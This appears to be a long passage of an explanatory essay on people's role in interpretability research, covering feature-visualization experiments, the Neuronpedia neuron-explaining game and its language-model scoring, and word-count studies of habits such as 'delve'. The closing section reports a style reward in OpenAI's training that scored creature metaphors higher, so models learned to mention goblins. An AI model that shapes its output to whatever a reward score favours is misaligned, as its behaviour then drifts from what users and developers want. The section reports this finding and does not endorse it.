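This p-value means that if experts and lay people were equally good on average, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in 44 percent of such experiments. So there was no evidence of a gap, but this doesn't show that the groups are equal, because a small experiment can easily miss a moderate gap. For synthetic images with nine examples on each side, the published error bars imply that individual scores varied by about ten percentage points around the average. With that much variation, groups of 13 and 10 people would have to differ by about eight points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. The actual test combined all the conditions and was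 probably somewhat more sensitive, but it could still have missed a gap of a few points. To show that the groups are equal for practical purposes, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a gap matters, then recruit enough people to rule out anything larger.

Any gap between experts and lay people is probably much smaller than the 19-point gap between photographs and synthetic images, so the kind of example seems to matter more than whether the viewer knows how the network works.

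The choice between the two new photographs was also deliberately easy. One came from the 110 most activating of 50,000 photographs and the other from the 20 least activating. For a unit that responds to dogs' faces, the choice might be between a spaniel and a bridge. Someone who thought the unit responded to fur, animals or the colour brown would also choose the spaniel. Some participants worked by elimination. If one photograph obviously resembled the least activating examples, they chose the other, without needing any idea of what the unit responded to.

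Most of what a network processes lies between these extremes, where a person might have to choose between a spaniel and a distant wolf. A unit might also respond at 70 percent of its maximum to something that never appears among the top examples. Borowski and colleagues used extremes to measure the best that people could do, and warned that results might be worse with less extreme photographs.

Borowski and colleagues also looked at which units gave people trouble. The easy units tended to respond to clear shapes or parts of objects. The hard ones often had examples that looked very different from each other, depended on small details such as eyes, or didn't match any familiar idea. For one unit, only four of ten participants chose correctly with synthetic examples but nine did with photographs. For another, participants did better with the synthetic examples. So people may fail on a unit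 because of the examples they are shown, and people who choose correctly may still be unable to write down what the unit responds to. The researchers said they were often surprised when participants chose correctly, and didn't know how the participants had done it.

### Harder questions and larger crowds

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested whether people could predict how covering part of a photograph would affect a unit's activation. They took a photograph that strongly activated the unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering part of it. The patch was placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants saw nine examples and chose the copy that would still activate the unit more strongly. If the photograph showed a dog on a lawn,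 the label "dog" wouldn't be enough, because participants had to work out whether the unit was responding to the dog's head, its fur or the grass.

The main results come from 250 Mechanical Turk workers, 50 for each kind of example. Following instructions that required no knowledge of machine learning, they chose which image a machine "favored". Their accuracy was 68 percent with synthetic examples and 66 to 67 percent with photographs and other kinds. It was 60 percent with no examples, presumably because people can guess that covering the main object matters more than covering the sky.

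The examples therefore added only six to eight points. People who can tell which photograph a unit responds to often can't tell which part of the photograph matters. This is a problem when collecting descriptions from the public, because a volunteer who writes "dogs" after seeing nine photographs of dogs may be describing something that appears alongside what the unit detects. The synthetic images, which were meant to separate the two, had no clear advantage over photographs here either.

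Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated part of the 2020 experiment on Mechanical Turk, and photographs again helped people more than synthetic images did. This suggests that the original result didn't depend on the laboratory conditions, in which participants sat in a darkened room with their chins on a rest.

Running such experiments online allowed them to be much larger. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) reused the choice between two photographs and collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 workers, on 767 units in nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million adjustable parameters. Some had trained on about a million images, and others on 400 million.

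When the examples were photographs, people scored about 80 percent on every network, though slightly lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet (another name for the Inception V1 network of the earlier experiments). Networks that classified pictures more accurately were no easier for people to interpret, much as the topic models that predicted text better didn't always have more sensible groups of words. There had been reasons to expect bigger networks to be easier to interpret. A network with more units has less need for one unit to respond to several unrelated things, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on the same properties of a picture.

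The 80 percent score is somewhat encouraging for citizen science, since it came from crowd workers looking at randomly chosen units. But the workers were experienced and had passed practice trials and attention checks, and the photographs were again the most and least activating ones. Zimmermann and colleagues report that scores fell dramatically when they used less extreme photographs. So the workers could recognise what a unit responds to most strongly, but had a much poorer idea of how it behaves the rest of the time.

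The study covers single units in image networks from 2023 and earlier. It doesn't show whether people find sparse autoencoder (SAE) features easier to interpret than single units, or whether the findings also apply to text.

### Putting the pattern into words

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe SAE features as well as make predictions about them. (The hypothesis is that a network's activations are sums of many separate directions, each corresponding to an idea a person could understand.) The researchers trained SAEs on the activations of networks that process images. They then divided photographs of birds into 16 squares each and scored every square 0, 1 or 2 for how strongly it activated a feature. Participants saw five scored photographs and wrote down what they thought the feature responded to, then predicted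 the scores of all 160 squares in ten new photographs. Doing this for two features took 25 minutes on average, and the researchers limited each person to two to avoid overloading them.

Most participants described the features correctly. One feature responded to tree branches and the other to water, and people wrote descriptions like "tree branches" and "water, soft shapes". Another participant noticed that the first feature was related to the area around the bird, but thought it might concern the bird's habitat or size.

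The predictions were harder. Chiaburu and colleagues scored them by correlation, where 1 means predicted and actual activations rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The average was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. A language model scored 0.66 and 0.88 on the same tasks, even though it saw only written captions of the squares.

Someone can know that a feature responds to water without knowing whether a narrow strip of water should score 1 or 2. One participant saw a clear difference between squares scored 0 and squares scored 1, but couldn't tell the higher scores apart. The amount of detail in people's descriptions also seems to have mattered. In six of the photographs, the feature wasn't active at all. The seven participants who recognised all or nearly all of these had written more detailed descriptions than the others.

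This is a small study, and it probably makes naming look easier than it is. The researchers dropped five of the 21 people who started because their descriptions were missing or too vague, such as "an object part". Branches and water are also easy to recognise, and many features respond to less familiar things. It is unclear how many participants had a background in machine learning.

Asking people to judge existing descriptions also has a weakness, as La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) found in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*. A compositional explanation joins several labels with logical connectives, as in "(cat AND white) OR dog". They had 100 people rate explanations from three methods on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings covered whether the labels matched anything in the regions that activated the neuron, whether they were at the right level of detail, and whether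 they were relevant to the network's task.

For one network, which identified bird species, a method with a fixed vocabulary often gave labels such as "bird" or "animal". These are nearly useless because every photograph the network classifies contains a bird. Yet participants rated this method's explanations 3.22 for level of detail, almost the same as the 3.27 they gave the more specific explanations from La Rosa and Gilpin's own method. La Rosa and Gilpin comment that non-experts find it hard to give a label like "bird" a low score.

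The participants weren't rating carelessly. On relevance, they gave the general labels 2.59, the more specific ones 4.30, and only 1.51 to those from a method that borrowed labels from an unrelated set of photographs and sometimes produced "pool table". When asked directly, they could see that a label was no help in identifying birds. But "bird" was true of every photograph they saw, and nothing on the screen showed that it was too broad. Labelling a feature "capital letters" when it responds only to shouting is the same mistake. To catch it, people need to see a photograph that contains a bird but doesn't activate the neuron.

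### What makes a task suitable for non-specialists

Comparing these experiments suggests that a task suits the public when it uses material people can read without training, asks for a short judgment, gives immediate feedback on whether they were right, and avoids technical notation. None of the experiments was designed to find out which tasks suit the public.

Photographs worked better than synthetic images because people are used to looking at photographs, but the material doesn't have to be familiar. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) showed 98 English speakers handwritten digits in Kannada, a script used in southern India. A network had classified each digit, and participants judged whether it was right after looking at three examples of the digit it had chosen. They were judging the network's final answer rather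 than a neuron, but they were still comparing a new item with examples. Their judgments were correct 65 percent of the time when the examples were the ones the network treated as most similar to the new digit, and 70 percent of the time when the examples were more typical of their class.

People could compare shapes without knowing the script, and did a little better with well-chosen examples. But they rated the two sets of examples about equally helpful. Designers of volunteer projects should therefore measure which examples work, not just ask people which they like.

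Ford and Keane's participants also judged quickly, taking about 13 seconds per digit with the typical examples and 16 seconds with the others. The study of bird photographs took 25 minutes to cover two features. A volunteer with only a few minutes could finish a useful number of short judgments, but might abandon a grid of 160 squares halfway through.

The evidence that feedback helps is weaker. In the 2020 experiment, lay participants in particular said that seeing the right answer after each trial helped them learn new strategies. Scores were lower in the experiment with covered patches, which gave no feedback in its main trials, but its question was also harder, so comparing the two experiments doesn't show how much feedback helps.

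Avoiding notation mostly means describing the task differently. People can look for the pictures a program responds to most strongly without knowing the word "activation". If they are given "(cat AND white) OR dog", they have to work out what the formula means before they can judge whether it fits. The studies didn't compare technical and plain instructions directly, so the benefit of plain wording is a reasonable guess based on how well people did with plain instructions.

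These conditions favour prediction and odd-one-out tasks, but a program can give immediate feedback only when the researcher already has the answer. If a volunteer correctly picks the barge on the Danube, the researcher learns nothing new about how the neuron responds to that snippet. Many such answers can help the researcher judge whether people find the neuron readable and decide where to look next. But a researcher who wants to know what the neuron responds to needs a description, and nobody can mark a description immediately.

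One way around this is to use the tasks in sequence. Volunteers could practise on prediction trials with feedback, much as Galaxy Zoo's visitors sorted 15 test galaxies before they began, and then write a description of a new feature. The next volunteer would see only that description and choose between two new snippets whose activations the researcher has already recorded. The snippets would have to be similar enough to expose a label that is too broad. For example, a volunteer given the description "capital letters" could only guess between an acronym and a shouted sentence in all capitals.

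## A game in which players explained neurons: Neuronpedia, 2023 to 2024

In the summer of 2023 Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, launched Neuronpedia, a website that asked the public to write descriptions of this kind. Players read snippets of text that strongly activated one neuron in GPT-2 small, then wrote a few words about what the neuron responded to. The game scored each description by having a language model use it to predict the neuron's activations, so scoring did not depend on other volunteers. How informative the game's results are depends largely on how good this scoring was.

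### What players saw and did

Lin described Neuronpedia as a word association game. Each neuron was a "puzzle" and the snippets that activated it most were the "clues". Players also saw any explanations that GPT-4 or earlier players had written, and could vote for one, write a new one, or skip the neuron. The game began with the neurons in layer 6, halfway through the model.

An advanced mode showed who had written each explanation and how it had scored. It also let players test their ideas by typing their own text and seeing how strongly the neuron responded. In the comments on Neuronpedia, one player suggested that a unit responded to titles containing "the" or "of". Another tried a sentence about two characters from the video game Diablo, Itherael the Archangel of Fate and Deckard Cain the Elder. The unit activated on "the" in both names, though very weakly in the second. It also responded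 to "Zeus" and "Majora's Mask", which contain neither word, almost as strongly as to its other examples. In a further comment, a player proposed that the unit might be anticipating a title, as in "Zeus the God of Lightning". A researcher could test that by setting the unit to zero and checking whether "the" becomes less probable as the next token.

Each score cost about $0.24 in computing fees, which Lin at first paid out of his own savings. He limited players to three new explanations a day, then raised the limit to ten. One player complained of reaching the limit of three just as the game was getting interesting. But a thousand players who each used all ten would have cost Lin $2,400 a day, and he hoped that millions of people would eventually play. Some players offered to keep writing without scores and let votes decide which explanations were best. Lin added a list where players could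 save drafts for later.

By version 1.0, Lin had turned the site into a role-playing game with pixel art, levels, a leaderboard and a shop. Players wrote explanations in Explain Mode and checked existing ones in Dig Mode, where they earned "Bones" to spend on things like a hat for their character's pet. Lin wanted to use the Dig Mode judgments to score the explanations, but he hadn't yet connected the two modes when he released that version. Even with the modes connected, players would not have received these scores immediately after writing an explanation.

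### How a language model scored an explanation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had introduced the scoring method that May in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They ran text through a version of GPT-2 and recorded one neuron's activation at each token. They gave GPT-4 some of this text with the activations, and it wrote a short explanation of the neuron. Then GPT-4, acting as a "simulator", predicted the activation at each token of some text using only the explanation. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In Lin's game, a player could write the explanation instead of GPT-4, but a language model was still the simulator.

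GPT-4 wrote each explanation from the 20 texts, out of 50,000, that activated the neuron most, according to *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht's 2024 notes for a university class. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that the method first sets negative activations to zero and converts the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10.

For example, a neuron might respond strongly to "red" and weakly to "pink". One player might explain it as "the word red" and another as "words for how something looks".

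| Token | Real activation | Simulated from "the word red" | Simulated from "words for how something looks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| big | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| red | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| and | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| pink | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| kite | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is a fraction calculated from how far each value is from its column's average. The numerator is the sum, over all tokens, of the real difference times the simulated one. The denominator is the square root of the product of two totals, which are the sums of the squared differences in each column. The real activations average 2, so their differences are −2, −2, 7, −2, 1 and −2, and the squares add up to 66. For the narrow explanation, the products add up to 70 and the squared simulated differences to about 83.3, so the correlation is 70 / √(66 × 83.3), or about 0.94. For the broad one, it is 36 / √(66 × 54), or about 0.60.

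Neither explanation is quite right. The narrow one misses "pink", but this lowers its score only slightly because the largest activations dominate a correlation. The overall level of the predictions doesn't affect the score, so a simulation of 0, 0, 3, 0, 1, 0 would score a perfect 1 even though its values for both colours are much too low.

The broad explanation did badly only because the sentence contained "big". EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the simulator works from the explanation "the word stop" on ten texts of 64 tokens each. Five contain "don't stop" once, and the other five don't contain "stop" at all. The simulator can predict a 10 at every "stop" and score a perfect 1. If one of the other five texts contained "stop" without "don't" or "won't", the score would fall only to about 0.91. EleutherAI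 therefore describes the method as biased toward recall, meaning that an explanation scores well if it covers everything that activates the feature, even if it covers other things too.

Lin noticed the same problem in the game. When a neuron's top snippets were all like "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", the best explanation should have been "cat with a color before it", but "the word 'cat'" often scored higher. He considered training a dedicated scoring model, relying on players' judgments from Dig Mode, or scoring with ordinary search patterns instead of a language model, but had finished none of these when he released version 1.0.

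Correlation also doesn't show whether an explanation captures what the neuron does for the rest of the model. Bills and colleagues had a stricter test, ablation scoring, which replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's output changed. They compared this with the change from holding the neuron at its average activation. The score was 1 if the simulated activations left the output unchanged and 0 if they did no better than the average. The test took too much computation for routine use, and Bills and colleagues found that correlation was a reasonable substitute. But *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, a 2023 study, tested GPT-4's explanations from the OpenAI project and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

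### What OpenAI found when people wrote the explanations

Bills and colleagues also had contractors write explanations to compare with GPT-4's. In its announcement of the paper, OpenAI reported that stronger models wrote better explanations, but that even GPT-4's were worse than people's. According to Atkinson and Feucht, people were also better than the models at simulating activations from an explanation. People who judged explanations directly preferred those that the automatic method scored highly, which is some evidence that the scores reflected the quality of the explanations.

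GPT-4's explanations were mostly poor by OpenAI's measure. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in the larger GPT-2, or about a third of one percent, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI said that most of these well-explained neurons weren't very interesting, and that GPT-4 had explained many interesting neurons poorly.

So in mid-2023 there was a good reason to ask people for help, though OpenAI's writers were paid contractors and not volunteers.

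### What it means that half the players' explanations beat GPT-4's

Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, reports that the game collected more than 10,000 explanations from players and that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. At the release of version 1.0, Lin had reported more than 3,000 explanations, over half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Both sets of figures come from the project, and Lin gives no breakdown by player or neuron.

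Players' explanations beat GPT-4's about half the time. Taken at face value, this means that players and GPT-4 were about equally good at explaining neurons. It is therefore weaker evidence of people's skill than OpenAI's finding that people did better.

The comparison also favored the players. They could vote for an explanation they thought was good, or skip the neuron. They had most reason to write a new one when GPT-4's looked wrong, and those were presumably the neurons on which GPT-4 was easiest to beat. A random sample of neurons might have given a lower figure.

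The players could also read GPT-4's explanation before writing their own. A player who saw "words about sport" could notice that every snippet was about football and write "football match reports" instead. That would be an improvement, but the player would have edited GPT-4's work. OpenAI found that GPT-4 could raise its own scores by thinking up counterexamples and revising its explanation, so part of the players' success may have come simply from revising an existing explanation.

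Some players also tried several times. One apologised in the comments for "spamming answers" while testing which phrasing would score better. Another submitted a second, slightly worse version of an answer because the site hadn't shown the first one beating GPT. If a player and GPT-4 are equally good and each attempt's score varies independently, a player who makes three attempts has a 75 percent chance of beating GPT-4's single attempt at least once. Repeated attempts would inflate the result if Lin counted only the best ones, but not if he counted every submission, and he doesn't say which he did.

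An explanation could score higher than GPT-4's and still be poor. Atkinson and Feucht give an average score of 0.147 for the neurons in one layer of OpenAI's project. On such a neuron, a player could beat a GPT-4 explanation that scored 0.12 with one that scored 0.15, and a researcher would learn little from either.

Some players doubted the judge. One wrote that "the correct answer got a very low ranking", and another complained about "GPT's incorrect answer, which scores more points". Some of the comments went against the writer's own interest, which makes them harder to dismiss as complaints about losing. One player who had written the top-scoring explanation for a neuron said that another player's was better.

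*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) gives their complaints some support. It examined 400 neurons from OpenAI's project. For each neuron, OpenAI's files listed the scoring texts that activated it strongly before those chosen at random. Chen wrote a rule that ignored the explanation and predicted activity throughout the first five texts. It scored 0.227 on average, while GPT-4's simulator, which was given the explanation, scored 0.160. Chen came up with the rule after seeing the data, so its score is probably somewhat too high, but a rule that contains no information about the neuron should score well below the simulator.

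The rule works because the method pools the tokens from all the texts before computing the correlation. A simulator can therefore raise its score by predicting which texts activate the neuron, even if it can't predict which words do. Suppose the neuron's real activations are 0, 9, 0 on one text and 0, 0, 0 on another. A simulator that predicts 5, 5, 5 for the first and 0, 0, 0 for the second scores about 0.45, even though it hasn't identified the right word.

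This doesn't automatically favour GPT-4 over the players if both explanations are scored on the same texts, but it could favour explanations that name a topic over those that name a word. "Football", for example, might lead the simulator to raise its predictions throughout a match report, even though the neuron responds only to the scores. One early player advised others that many neurons responded to very specific keywords or turns of phrase, rather than the vague topics named in most of the automatic suggestions. If that was true, the players' explanations were sometimes better than their scores indicated.

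The scores can't settle this because they are themselves in doubt. People who hadn't seen the scores would have to test both explanations on new text.

### Objections from the first players

Lin announced the game on an online forum where many readers follow AI research, and they quickly found problems. He had already listed several himself, including that neurons might be the wrong thing to study and that the scoring might be too poor to fix.

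Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose database Neuroscope supplied some of the game's material, thought the main problem was that neurons are often polysemantic. He called this "pretty insurmountable" but didn't think it made the idea unworkable, and suggested a button for reporting that a neuron was a mess. This would have been more informative than skipping, which could also mean that the player was bored. Lin considered adding the button and encouraging explanations like "cat or tomato or purple". Another player wanted to list each meaning separately. Lin saw advantages in this, since a single explanation with five meanings would be unwieldy and players could resubmit it with the meanings in a different order. But players would then have to vote for several explanations of the same neuron, and the game moved on after one vote.

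Several researchers went further and said that the game should use combinations of neurons instead. One pointed out that two neurons might activate on similar words but do quite different things in the model, which no list of snippets would reveal. OpenAI's project supports the case for combinations. When Bills and colleagues searched for combinations of neurons that were easy to explain, the combinations averaged a score of 0.718 in the layer where single neurons averaged 0.147. However, they had chosen the combinations to maximise this score, which explains part of the gap. Lin responded to the objection by adding to the game about 3,000 SAE features that three researchers had given him.

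Other players worried that seeing existing explanations would bias their own. One avoided looking at them until he had formed an opinion, and suggested that the site hide them until the player clicked. Lin agreed that this was a risk, but he wanted to avoid duplicates, which would clutter the list and split the vote. If four people voted for "banana", three for "bananas" and five for "cherry", "cherry" would win even though seven of the twelve voters wanted banana. Lin thought the site could detect near-duplicates and turn them into votes for the existing explanation, so that players could write independently.

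One player found that several of the snippets seemed to come from erotica. About half of the game's text came from a large collection of web pages. Lin had hoped to skip neurons with explicit snippets, but nearly all neurons had at least one snippet that was explicit or looked explicit to a filter, so almost none would have been left. He let players hide individual snippets instead, and left the filter off by default because hiding snippets makes explanations less accurate. A project for schools would probably have to turn the filter on by default, and its players might then see very little evidence for a neuron that responds to swearing.

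Signing in was also an obstacle, because players at first needed an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. One person did the first puzzle, reached the login page and left. Another answered a puzzle, logged in and found that the answer had gone. Lin later let players sign in with email, Apple or Google accounts, but conceded in *Neuronpedia*, the project's page on a funding site, that the introduction to the game "was and still is quite clunky". The early players were therefore people who followed AI research closely enough to see the announcement, and most already used GitHub. The game needed no technical knowledge, but we can't tell from the 10,000 explanations how well people without any would do.

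Lin worried about making the game fun. A word puzzle such as Wordle has a definite answer, so winning feels fair, but a neuron may have no neat answer, and a player who finds a good one can still get a bad score. He could have kept players happier with thousands of easy puzzles, but researchers would have learned little from them. One reader proposed a version where players see three examples and pick the odd one out. Lin liked the idea and imagined building several games on the same data.

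### Why the game closed

Lin closed the game in early 2024. He said it wasn't the best use of the site because it served only one part of one research question. The original hope was that players' explanations could help train models to explain neurons accurately. But other researchers needed somewhere to store their SAEs, search through features and test them on new text. Joseph Bloom, an SAE researcher, helped redirect the site to meet those needs.

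Funding may have made the choice easier, since a three-month grant had supported the game and the site then received a year of funding as a research platform. Lin doesn't say that too few people played or that their explanations were bad, so the closure isn't evidence that volunteers can't do this work. But he also mentions no discovery that came from the players' explanations, and no model trained on them, in his history of the project. By March 2025 the site held more than 50 million explanations, thousands of times as many as the players had written, because language models could produce them in bulk.

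Members of the public could still help after the change, and Lin and Bloom invited them to explore features, list interesting ones and leave comments. But they were now addressing people who already knew what an SAE was or were willing to read technical papers to find out.

As of 2026, Neuronpedia lets users search 50 million features and similar units, and programmers can use its tools from their own software. Lin and his coauthors posted updates in April and July of that year. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* and *Welcome to the J-Space* both present new research tools, and the first also features projects built by the site's users.

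A web search in 2026 found no volunteer project in which the public explains neurons or features, though it could easily have missed a small one. The most similar project is Click Me, a game that the US National Science Foundation describes as part of research into how people process images. Its players help explain human vision rather than a model's neurons, but the researchers want to use what they learn to build AI systems that see more as people do.

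People still judge explanations of neurons, but for pay. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) estimates that it costs about $600 to check one explanation of one neuron against 50,000 images, with three people looking at each image. That is 150,000 judgments at less than half a cent each. Checking a few thousand neurons this way could cost $1 million.

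## Noticing habits in what deployed models write

Each player of the Neuronpedia game had one neuron and one question to answer about it. People who use a chatbot for work or amusement have no such question, but they read a great deal of what the model writes, and some of them notice when the fifth cover letter opens the same way as the other four. A researcher can easily count a phrase once someone suspects that the model overuses it. (Programs that compare large collections of text can now suggest some candidates too.)

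Suppose a teacher remarks online that a chatbot keeps calling things "a testament to" something else. This is one person's impression, and the teacher may have forgotten the answers without the phrase. Other people search their own chats, post examples, and try a few prompts. If they find the phrase too, the habit isn't peculiar to the teacher's account or subject. But these examples can't show how common the phrase is, because people don't post answers that lack it. To measure that, someone has to choose a set of texts without checking for the phrase first, then count how many contain it.

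### What a count has to allow for

Suppose "a testament to" appears in 60 of 1,000 texts by the model and in 6 of 1,000 texts by people, making it ten times as frequent in the model's texts. This ratio has a wide 95 percent confidence interval, from about 4 to 23, because only six of the human texts contain the phrase. But even a ratio of 4 would be a large difference, so chance isn't the main concern.

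Differences in length are a bigger problem, because a longer text has more chances to contain the phrase. Suppose people and the model use the phrase equally often, so that any 100 words by either have a 0.6 percent chance of containing it. If the human texts are 100 words long, about 6 in 1,000 will contain the phrase. If the model's texts are 1,000 words long, each has ten chances, and the share with the phrase is 1 − 0.994<sup>10</sup>, or about 58 in 1,000.

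Subject matter can have the same effect. "Talk to your doctor" might appear in a tenth of all texts about health, whether a person or a model wrote them, and in no other texts. If the model's collection has 600 texts about health and the human collection has 60, the count will again be 60 to 6.

The ratio is therefore meaningful only if the two collections match in topic and length. One way to match them is to have the model write about the same subjects as the human texts, for the same kind of reader, and then cut both texts in each pair to the same number of words.

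Even then, a ratio of ten isn't enough to show who wrote any single text. Suppose the model wrote 100 of the 10,000 essays a school receives. About 6 of those contain the phrase, but so do about 59 of the 9,900 that pupils wrote themselves. A teacher who treated the phrase as proof that the model wrote an essay would be wrong about nine times out of ten.

### "Delve" in medical abstracts

In the spring of 2024, people on social media pointed out that the word "delve" had suddenly become common in scientific papers. Willison (2024), a programmer who keeps a blog of links, noted a claim that articles on PubMed, a database of biomedical research, used it 10 to 100 times more than they had a few years before.

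Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, measured the change in word use across 15.1 million PubMed abstracts. They had no list of which abstracts a model had helped to write, so they borrowed a method from studies of the COVID pandemic that estimated excess deaths by comparing actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. For each word, they took the share of abstracts that contained it in 2021 and 2022, extended the straight-line trend to 2024, and compared this forecast with the actual share.

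"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as forecast. "Potential" was already too common to increase that much, but it appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected. The ratio is better for finding rare words whose use rose unexpectedly, and the percentage-point gap is better for common ones.

In the pandemic years, nearly all the words with unusual increases were content words, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir", but in 2024 nearly all were style words that could appear in a paper on any subject. Two-thirds of the 379 style words were verbs.

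Each gap also gives a minimum for the share of abstracts that a model helped write. If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, and models are the only reason, then models helped write at least 5.2 percent of abstracts. Kobak and colleagues raised this minimum by counting abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. A set of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "within", gave a gap of 13.4 points, and a separate set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6. They estimated that models helped write at least 13.5 percent of abstracts. The true share was probably higher, since a model can edit an abstract without using any of these words.

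Mark Liberman was sceptical of an earlier version of the study, which had put the minimum at 10 percent. In Language Log's *Are LLMs writing PubMed articles?*, he calculated that forms of "delve" had become 16.7 times as frequent between 2022 and 2024 but still appeared in only 0.59 percent of PubMed's entries, far below 10 percent even if ChatGPT had written every one of them. He also showed that words gain and lose popularity over decades. "Explore" had been gaining on "investigate" for about 25 years, and "delve" had been gaining on "explore" since 2009.

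Liberman was right that "delve" can't support the 10 percent figure, but the estimate doesn't rest on it, and "delve" isn't among the ten common words. Changing fashion is a more serious problem, because a straight-line forecast allows for a steady rise in a word's use but not for one that speeds up. However, Kobak and colleagues found that from 2013 to 2019 no word exceeded its forecast by more than one percentage point in any year, while several style words did in 2024. Liberman also accepted that the long trends don't explain the sudden jump in "delve".

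One of his readers, a researcher with papers in PubMed, suggested that journals now accept more exploratory work, so more papers have reason to use words like "explore" and "delve". In Language Log's *The evolving PubMed landscape*, Liberman agreed that this was happening but thought it unclear whether the change was big enough to explain the increase in such words. This is the problem of mismatched topics again, because the abstracts of 2024 may cover different kinds of research from those of 2021.

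In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) compared abstracts written by people with ones ChatGPT wrote about the same research. They took 10,000 abstracts from 2020, had ChatGPT summarise each one, and then had it write a new abstract of about 200 words from the summary. Separately, they listed 50 words that had become much more common in real abstracts for no obvious reason. ChatGPT overused 21 of these words, including "delve", compared with the human abstracts. The comparison was needed because a rise in a word's use doesn't by itself show that ChatGPT favours it. The use of "mash", for example, had increased tenfold, but ChatGPT isn't known to favour it.

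The same kind of count has since produced a much larger estimate of how many scientists write with a model's help. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, point out that the gap between a word's actual and forecast frequency underestimates model use. In December 2025, "these" was in 50 percent of abstracts, against a forecast of 33 percent, a gap of 17 points. But a model can only add "these" to the 67 percent of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, so at least 17/67, or about 25 percent, of abstracts were written with a model's help.

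With larger sets of words, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 68 percent of abstracts and 89 percent of full papers showed signs of a model's help that month. These figures are estimates rather than minimums, because the researchers assume that nearly every text a model has edited contains at least one word from the set. The estimates also rely on a forecast that extends three years past its data, and people may have since picked up the words from models and started using them unaided.

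In their results, length affected the estimate, which was 54 percent for whole Methods sections and 32 percent for random 255-word passages from those sections. A longer text gives a model more chances to use one of its habitual words and the writer more chances to ask for help, so comparing sections of different lengths would be misleading.

### Where the word came from

The journalist Alex Hern suggested that "delve" came from the people who rate models' answers during training. Companies show raters two answers to the same request and train the model to write more like the one the raters prefer. As Willison summarises the theory, companies hire many of these raters in countries such as Nigeria, where English is excellent, wages are low and formal writing has a slightly different vocabulary.

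Juzek and Ward looked for evidence of this in a collection of texts from different varieties of English, but did not find that the words ChatGPT overuses were especially common in any of them. The collection had only about a million words for most varieties, though, which isn't much for studying a rare verb. The overused words were also much rarer in Wikipedia, news and scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's output, so the model probably wasn't just matching how often they appeared in its training data.

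The raters' preferences may still be responsible for the overused words, even if their dialect isn't. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared two versions of Meta's model Llama, one from before training on human preferences and one from after it. Both versions continued the first halves of the same 9,853 abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the earlier version's text and 51.4 times in the later version's. The later version used 814 words significantly more often than the earlier one did, and it used 813 of those more often than the human authors did in the original second halves. The two versions differ in other ways too, but Juzek and Ward consider the preference training the most plausible cause.

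The researchers then tested whether people prefer texts with these words. They recruited 400 crowd workers, mostly in Africa, and showed them pairs of abstracts with the same content and nearly the same length. One abstract in each pair had many more of the words. After the researchers dropped people who failed attention checks, answered too fast or finished too little, 4,039 choices remained. People chose the version with more of the words 52.4 percent of the time.

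A preference that slight could still matter, because training applies it over a huge number of comparisons. But the evidence for it is weaker than the published significance test suggests, because the test treats every choice as independent, although each person made up to 20. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between abstracts, and its reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The 52.4 percent result is therefore only about one and a half standard errors above 50, which could easily happen by chance. People also preferred the other version when the wordier one contained "nuanced". So there is a good candidate for the cause of "delve", but nobody has confirmed it.

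### Goblins

OpenAI traced another verbal habit much further, because it could examine its own models' training. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had begun putting goblins, gremlins and similar creatures into their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. "Goblin" had become 175 percent more common in ChatGPT since the release, and "gremlin" 52 percent more common.

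OpenAI didn't find this very alarming. Then its staff and users noticed more mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. Its responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the rest of ChatGPT's.

The instructions for "Nerdy" asked for playful language, which explained part of this. To find the rest of the explanation, OpenAI took responses the model had written during training and compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same task that didn't. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, an automatic score designed to encourage the nerdy style tended to be higher for the responses with creatures. Since training makes high-scoring responses more likely, the model learned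 to mention goblins.

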